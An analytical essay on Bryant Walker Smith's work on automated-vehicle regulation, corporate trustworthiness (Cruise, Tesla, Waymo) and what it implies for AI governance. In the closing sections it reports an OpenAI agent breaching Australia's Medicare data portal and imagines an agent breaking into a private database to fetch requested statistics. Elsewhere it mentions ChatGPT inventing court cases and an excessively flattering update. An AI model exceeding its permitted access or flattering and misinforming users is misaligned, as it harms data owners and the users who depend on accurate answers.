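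The two differ because people wrote traffic laws expecting to break them a little. As Smith explains in the web version, *Ideal enforcement*, officials set many speed limits at a level that 15% of drivers will exceed. It's also unclear how to count offences when a computer monitors driving. Someone who speeds for two 20-minute stretches in an hour might have committed one offence, two or forty. Perfect enforcement would probably make roads safer and slower. It would also be hard on marginalized people, such as those who drive an unregistered car to an unlicensed job.

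Companies could police how people behave on the road. A carmaker could prevent speeding, report it to the police or ban the offender from its services. Smith imagines a pedestrian who steps in front of a large internet company's AV. The company identifies the person by face or phone and suspends their account with its shopping site, without a trial and perhaps without the person having broken any law. Governments could also gain power from the cameras on AVs. Smith told senators that companies let governments obtain information for which they would otherwise need a warrant. AV companies have said they do not automatically hand over what officials request, but Smith wants the law to guarantee everyone this protection.

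Smith and Wansley's support for automated enforcement is largely compatible with these fears, because *Ideal enforcement* recommends that governments concentrate on decisions made before anyone drives, in the design of roads, vehicles and regulations. A narrow street with speed cushions slows every driver without recording anyone. A speed limiter can do the same if it keeps its data inside the car. Both restrict human authority more tightly than a police officer with a radar gun does, but give a company or government less information about where people go.

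### Did distrust sink the federal bills?

Power was also at issue when Congress considered two bills in 2017 and 2018 to set national rules. Many of the larger AV developers generally supported the bills, which would have let manufacturers sell far more vehicles that did not meet existing federal standards and would have limited what states could require. The House passed its bill by voice vote in September 2017. The Senate's bill got through committee but never received a floor vote. In the chapter's abstract, Smith attributes the failure to a lack of trust in technologies and institutions.

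The Senate's proceedings suggest a more specific explanation. A group of Democratic senators held up the bill over its safety requirements, its effect on state law and its failure to ban forced arbitration, which would have kept injured passengers out of court. Trial lawyers, who had a professional interest in lawsuits, pressed the arbitration issue. Leaders needed every senator's consent to pass the bill quickly, so a few senators could block it until time ran out at the end of 2018. The bill's wording was also a problem. In the notes to its model act, which Smith helped to write, the Uniform Law Commission described the two federal bills as having "ambiguously expanded" preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Even a senator who trusted AV companies could have opposed the bill because its effect on state law was unclear.

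Distrust helps explain why these terms mattered so much. People who expect a company to treat them fairly worry less about losing the right to sue it, and states that trust NHTSA give up their own powers more readily. But the House passed its bill despite the same distrust, and the senators were asking for specific changes. The distrust Smith cites is best understood as a reason the two sides found it hard to compromise, and the Senate's procedure and the disputed clauses as the reasons the bill died.

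### The trustworthy company

Smith's response was not to ask how companies could make the public trust them. People's opinions about AVs change quickly, and advertising can change them. Smith's 2019 slides ask instead whether a company is worthy of trust, which depends on how it behaves. The current wording, in *The Trustworthy Company*, has three parts:

1. The company shares its safety philosophy. It explains what it is doing, why it believes this to be reasonably safe and why the public can believe it.
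2. It makes a promise. It will market only what it reasonably believes to be safe, be candid about limitations and failures, and make things right when it fails.
3. It keeps the promise by managing public expectations, supervising the product throughout its life, and mitigating harm promptly, fully and publicly.

The slides also list five ways a company can betray the public. It can exaggerate what its product does, misrepresent the evidence, leave its technology out of date, abuse the litigation process, or insist on keeping settlements secret. Smith wrote the list in 2019, four years before the industry's best-known scandal, so he did not design it to fit that case.

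In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet. Smith told senators that Cruise quickly shared video to show that the other driver had hit her first, but neither showed nor mentioned the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the full video to regulators over a poor internet connection and had failed to point out what it showed. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive them. Cruise accepted the findings. Later that year Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000.

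Even on the most charitable account, Cruise was not as candid as Smith requires. Its employees knew the most important fact about the crash and left others to discover it. The confidential settlement with the pedestrian is harder to judge, because an injured person may want privacy as much as the company does.

The Tesla case began in Florida in 2019, when a driver using the company's driver assistance system went through a stop sign and hit two people, killing one and seriously injuring the other. For years Tesla insisted that it did not have key data about the crash. Then an independent expert recovered the data from a part of the car, and Tesla acknowledged that it had a copy on its own servers. Its lawyers said the company had not known this and denied hiding anything. If that is true, Tesla did not lie, but it still failed to find evidence it had while a bereaved family was asking for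 it.

Tesla blamed the driver, who had his foot on the accelerator and had been reaching for a dropped phone. In August 2025 the jury assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla called the verdict wrong and said it would appeal. On February 20, 2026, the trial judge upheld the award and concluded that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

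Smith cites "Full Self-Driving", Tesla's name for a later driver assistance system, as a breach that anyone can see before a crash. He asks in his slides why the public should believe a company that calls its system safe if it cannot believe that company about "full self driving". Tesla replies that it tells drivers to pay attention, and it has added "(Supervised)" to the name. But in a post that Smith reproduced in the CCMTA slides, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, explained that the company called a feature "beta" so that drivers wouldn't get comfortable. If Musk thinks one cautious word can keep drivers alert, he can hardly argue that "full self-driving" has no effect on them. Waymo told California's regulator that companies should not be allowed to market supervised systems as "self-driving", though Waymo would benefit from such a rule.

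Smith told senators that the victims in Florida could sue Tesla only because they were not its customers. Customers of many companies agree in advance, often as a condition of service, to take any dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court. They commonly give up the right to join a class action as well. Lawyers call this forced arbitration. Companies defend it as quicker and cheaper than court. Tesla has let buyers opt out by sending a letter within 30 days. Smith accepts that a trustworthy company might use arbitration if it is accessible, transparent, voluntary and open to review. If arbitration is better for customers, a company could offer it after the dispute arises and let them choose.

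Forced arbitration could do particular harm in robotaxis. Blind passengers who dislike the terms cannot choose to drive instead. Smith cites a survey of blind and low-vision people in which 60% of those who mainly used ride-hailing reported discrimination in these services. One refused trip is rarely worth a legal case, even when a thousand such refusals would show a pattern. Private hearings and bans on class actions make that pattern hard to find, so regulators may never learn of it.

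### Can a company fake trustworthiness?

One objection is that trustworthiness has no unit of measurement and a company can make a show of it. Waymo's conduct after the San Francisco outage shows how hard it would be to score a company on trustworthiness. Waymo published an explanation within three days, for which Smith gave it credit. On January 9 it refused to tell the state commission how many vehicles had stalled, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. Three weeks later it voluntarily disclosed the number of stops, reserved the right to keep such figures confidential in future, and told the commission that the outage raised no safety issue for its new rules.

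In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, Wang (2026) reports that a Waymo manager accepted "full responsibility for the communication gaps" at a city hearing in March. But SFCTA records that the company declined to disclose how many remote assistants it has for each vehicle, the number an outsider would most need to judge whether the stalls could happen again.

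Smith argues that regulators should require a company to publish its safety case, then identify and question the assumptions in it, rather than try to measure the company's character. For Waymo, one such assumption would have been that an assistant can answer promptly whenever a vehicle requests help. Any competent reader could have asked what would happen if every traffic light in a district failed at once. A company can still write a polished safety case that omits its worst problem, but it will then have made a specific public statement that a court or regulator can later prove false.

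Punishing early breaches helps for a similar reason. Outsiders can't prove that a company is honest, but a regulator can establish that it filed a false report or gave a product a misleading name. A lack of known breaches proves little, so this method is better at excluding bad companies than at certifying good ones. The punishment also has to be large enough to matter to the company. A $500,000 fine was trivial for Cruise, which had General Motors' backing. California's suspension of Cruise's driverless permits within weeks of the crash hurt far more, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

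All of this requires regulators with enough staff to read a long technical argument and notice what is missing. Smith told senators in February 2026 that recent cuts had devastated NHTSA's automated driving team, and that a single McDonald's would easily have more workers.

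## Which lessons from automated driving apply to AI in general?

Smith ends the chapter's abstract by saying that how companies should earn people's trust is an essential issue for AI generally, not only in transport. In 2023, after ChatGPT had made generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request) famous, he returned to the comparison in a talk called *What Automated Driving Can Teach Us About Generative AI*. The slides list each lesson in a few words, without examples from driving or AI, so the examples that follow are not Smith's.

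### Old law and inflated expectations

According to the slides, existing law still applies to new technology, though applying it can take some "legal creativity". In a 2012 paper, Smith concluded that automated vehicles were probably legal in the United States, even though New York required drivers to keep a hand on the wheel. A Canadian tribunal likewise applied existing law to AI in a case where Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a bereaved customer that he could claim a discount after flying. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$800 for negligent misrepresentation. The ruling is close to Smith's view that companies act through their machines.

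Smith also warned that hype hides how well a technology performs. The death of Joshua Brown shows the danger. His Tesla hit a truck in Florida in May 2016 while its driver assistance system was on. Jack Stilgoe writes in *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the system was on for 37 and a half minutes of Brown's 40-minute trip, and that his hands were off the wheel for 37 of them. Five months after the crash, Elon Musk described a new Tesla as having "full self-driving hardware". In 2023 a New York lawyer similarly trusted ChatGPT too much and filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. He told the judge he had taken it for a "super search engine".

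Disappointment can mislead people as well. Smith's slide links to the "hype cycle", a curve from the consultancy Gartner on which expectations soar, collapse and partly recover. Many people dismissed robotaxis when companies missed their early deadlines, but Waymo now carries passengers in several American cities. People who still judge AI by the chatbot that invented court cases are making the same mistake.

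### Who has to prove what

In his talk, Smith asks whether a developer must prove that its system is safe or a regulator must prove that it is dangerous, and what should happen when nobody knows. American governments give different answers for cars. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator, NHTSA, must establish a defect before it can force a recall. California requires companies to get permits before they carry passengers without a driver.

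The choice of who bears the burden of proof matters most when evidence is scarce. A developer cannot gather enough miles to prove an AV safe until its vehicles are on the road, so a rule that requires proof first would keep them off the road. If the regulator must prove danger instead, people may ride for years in a vehicle that nobody has shown to be safe.

AI developers can face the same problem before anyone outside the company has used their product. Suppose a company tests whether a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and the results are inconclusive. The company can release the model if the regulator must prove it dangerous, but not if the company must prove it safe.

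A safety case is a compromise because it requires evidence but not statistical certainty. The industry supports the idea. In *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, Farrah (2026) spoke for the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, which he runs, and asked the Senate Commerce Committee to require safety cases. He noted that the UK's AI Security Institute had proposed them for AI systems too.

Farrah wants developers to provide the document on request. Smith told the same hearing that it must be "a living document", because vehicles stay on the road for decades and can outlast the companies that made them. Regular updates matter at least as much for AI, since a developer may change a model several times a year and give it new tools in between. A safety case for a chatbot that only answers questions is little evidence that the same model is safe once it can send emails and spend money.

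### When one company makes everyone's decisions

According to another of Smith's slides, centralization may matter more than automation. The slide cites an article about milk pasteurization, perhaps because a large dairy mixes milk from many farms. Milk from one sick cow can then infect customers across a city, but pasteurizing the mixed milk at a single plant can also protect them all.

A careless human driver endangers the people nearby, whereas a software fault may be in every vehicle of a fleet, and the company can correct it in all of them at once. Similarly, a chatbot can give bad advice to far more people, and more quickly, than a human adviser could, and its developer can correct it for all of them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users, and made it excessively flattering. The company withdrew the update within days.

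In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023), an article for IEEE Spectrum, the engineer and former NHTSA safety adviser Missy Cummings traced such faults to the people who write the software. She argued that automation moves human error from the driver to them rather than removing it. She also warned that AI fails in ways that are hard to predict and needs constant maintenance as the world changes. These lessons apply well to other AI. Her claim that statistical prediction is no substitute for judgment under uncertainty is harder to assess. Waymo's safety record is evidence against a strong version of it, but the vehicles that stopped at dark traffic lights to request help support it.

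Stilgoe was more concerned with who learns from the failures. Air crash investigators publish what they find, so every airline can learn from one airline's accident. After Brown's death, investigators established that the Tesla had failed to detect the truck, but they could not determine why from the data. Stilgoe called the result a "privatization of learning" and argued that these vehicles should be governed democratically. His argument goes further than Smith's test of a trustworthy company, because an honest company could publish the details of every crash and still decide alone how a city's streets should change.

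Smith shares some of this concern and called power "the key question" in the 2023 talk. In his answers to senators, he suggested that AI agents might also spread power more evenly by finding people with similar needs and coordinating their bargaining with companies. That would depend on who controls the agents, since an agent supplied by a large retailer is unlikely to organize a boycott of that retailer.

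### Should one national rule replace state laws?

Smith told senators that federal preemption of state laws on automated driving was "at best premature", partly because nobody can be sure what a preemption clause will do until courts have interpreted it. He cited two Supreme Court cases about the same vehicle safety law. In the first, federal standards let carmakers choose between airbags and automatic seatbelts, and the court barred a crash victim's lawsuit over a missing airbag. In the second, the standards let carmakers choose between two kinds of seatbelt, and the court allowed a lawsuit over a missing shoulder belt.

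The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would add much more wording for courts to interpret. According to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026), it would set safety standards, preempt state AV laws and let companies build vehicles without steering wheels. Smith sent senators a dozen questions about its preemption language. Three of them show the difficulty:

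- One clause stops states from prohibiting a manufacturer from offering an AV for sale. Another preserves state laws relating to the sale of AVs. How can both be true?
- The bill might stop NHTSA from requiring basic manual controls in robotaxis. Could a city still require them, so that a firefighter can move a stalled vehicle?
- The bill's safety case might describe a vehicle only when it is new. Could a state require an update ten years later?

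The second is a practical problem. Smith pointed out that firefighters in bulky gloves may not be able to use a phone, and may not hear a remote assistant over the noise of an emergency.

Smith wants Congress to direct and fund the transport department to write federal rules, and he expects many states to defer to the department once it has done so. He compares local control in the meantime to a boiler's steam release valve. He wouldn't advise any community to ban AVs, but he thinks people are more willing to discuss a technology when they are free to refuse it.

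The companies argued for one national rule at the same hearing, in February 2026. According to Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Commerce Holds Long-Awaited AV Hearing*, Tesla vice president Lars Moravy complained that differing state laws create uncertainty. Waymo's Peña also wanted a federal framework to overcome the fragmentation. Farrah counted 26 states with laws on deploying AVs and argued that only the federal government can set uniform rules for how companies design and build the vehicles. He warned that American companies were competing with China at a disadvantage.

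Farrah is right about design, since no carmaker can sensibly build a different vehicle for each state. But federal law already stops states from setting their own versions of federal vehicle standards, so Congress could write standards for automated vehicles without a broad new preemption clause. The argument about China is weaker. Smith replied that Congress cannot preempt Chinese law, and that a company in China must negotiate with each city where it wants to run vehicles without a safety driver.

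Congress has found it easier to agree on automated trucks, which often cross state lines, than on the SELF DRIVE Act. A House subcommittee advanced the Act by 12 votes to 11 on February 10. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Debbie Dingell, a Democrat who had co-sponsored it, withdrew her support and voted against it. In May another House committee voted 62 to 2 for a transport funding bill with national rules for automated trucks, including a safety case. In June, Peters, Fischer and Little reported in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) that the SELF DRIVE Act still lacked bipartisan agreement, although its backers hoped to attach it to the funding bill. The funding bill was still in dispute in mid-November, when Wilson described a campaign against it in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026).

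Regulators are acting without waiting for Congress. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was working on safety requirements for how AVs behave on the road.

Smith's point about wording applies directly to AI legislation, where "developer" could be as hard to define as "manufacturer". His point about local knowledge applies less well. Firefighters and traffic officers see robotaxis every day, but no town official watches a chatbot answer residents' questions, and the chatbot works the same way in every state. The case for national rules on building and testing is therefore stronger for AI models than for cars, but it does not justify removing state laws before the national rules exist.

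### Judging frontier AI companies

Smith's proposal to judge the company as well as the product could also apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The two applications below are not Smith's.

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start before anyone has decided what they should check.

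AI auditors could begin with the promises companies make. If a company says that it tests every model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, an auditor can ask for the dates and results, and find out who had the authority to stop a release. This is much easier than deciding whether a model is safe, but a company can fully keep a promise that was too weak to begin with. Waymo's safety case programme passed its audit, and its vehicles still blocked streets in the San Francisco blackout. Smith told senators that regulators need "hackers in the broad and best sense", people who take a system apart and question its assumptions. AI auditors would need the same skills, and enough independence to apply them to the companies that pay them.

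Voluntary schemes have a poor record in automated driving. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that in June NHTSA withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary programme. Industry comments had suggested that few companies would join, and safety advocates had objected that a voluntary programme would not do enough. The six AI companies have at least agreed to take part in their scheme, but public pressure may be the only thing keeping them to that agreement.

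Smith's duty of candour is a good test of OpenAI's conduct in Australia. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that in June an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

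By Smith's standard, a company must deal with harm promptly, fully and publicly. If OpenAI knew about the breach in June, it did not act promptly. If it found out only in September, it had supervised its agent badly, which also falls short of the standard. Both failures have examples in the car industry. Cruise did not point out that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian, and Tesla said it had overlooked its own crash data.

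The word "publicly" needs some adjustment for computer security, because announcing a weakness before the victim has fixed it helps other attackers. OpenAI owed the Australian government a quick private warning first and a public account later. Candour matters even more after a computer intrusion than after a car crash, because a crash usually leaves wreckage and witnesses, while the company responsible for an intrusion may be the only one that knows about it.

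### Where the comparison weakens

General-purpose AI has no equivalent of crashes per mile. A mile is a reasonable unit of exposure for any driver, and police and insurers already count crashes. But the same AI model may write a poem, explain a rash and search a company's files within an hour. A model that makes a hundred spelling mistakes in a million answers also has a higher error rate than one that makes a single mistake in the same number of answers, even if that mistake poisons someone. Counting works better for narrow uses, since a hospital can compare the tumours an AI system misses with those its radiologists miss.

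This gives people more reason to judge the company, as Smith proposes, but it also makes their judgment harder to check. If an AV company exaggerates its safety, people will find out once its vehicles have driven enough miles. An AI company that exaggerates could keep its reputation for much longer.

Smith's approach also assumes that a company remains in control of its system. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that training produced, so anyone can download the model, change it and run it. The developer cannot monitor or recall those copies. There is a small precedent in driving. In 2016 the start-up Comma.ai cancelled a driver assistance kit after NHTSA demanded safety information, then released the software for anyone to use. The law could still hold the driver responsible, and the driver had a licence and a number plate. Someone who runs a downloaded AI model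 needs no equivalent of either. It is also unclear which firm should write the safety case if one trains a model, another alters it and a third offers it to the public.

Users also decide much more of what a general-purpose model does. A robotaxi passenger chooses a destination, and the company decides almost everything else. In his 2023 slides, Smith asks separately whether the goal and the means are appropriate, which is a useful way to divide responsibility. Someone who asks an AI agent to help defraud a pensioner is responsible for the goal. If a user asks for public statistics and the agent breaks into a private database to get them, the company should be responsible for the means.

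An AI company should also refuse to help with some goals, but it often can't tell which. A network's owner and a thief can use identical words to ask for help finding its weak points. By contrast, a robotaxi company rarely needs to know why someone wants to go to the airport.
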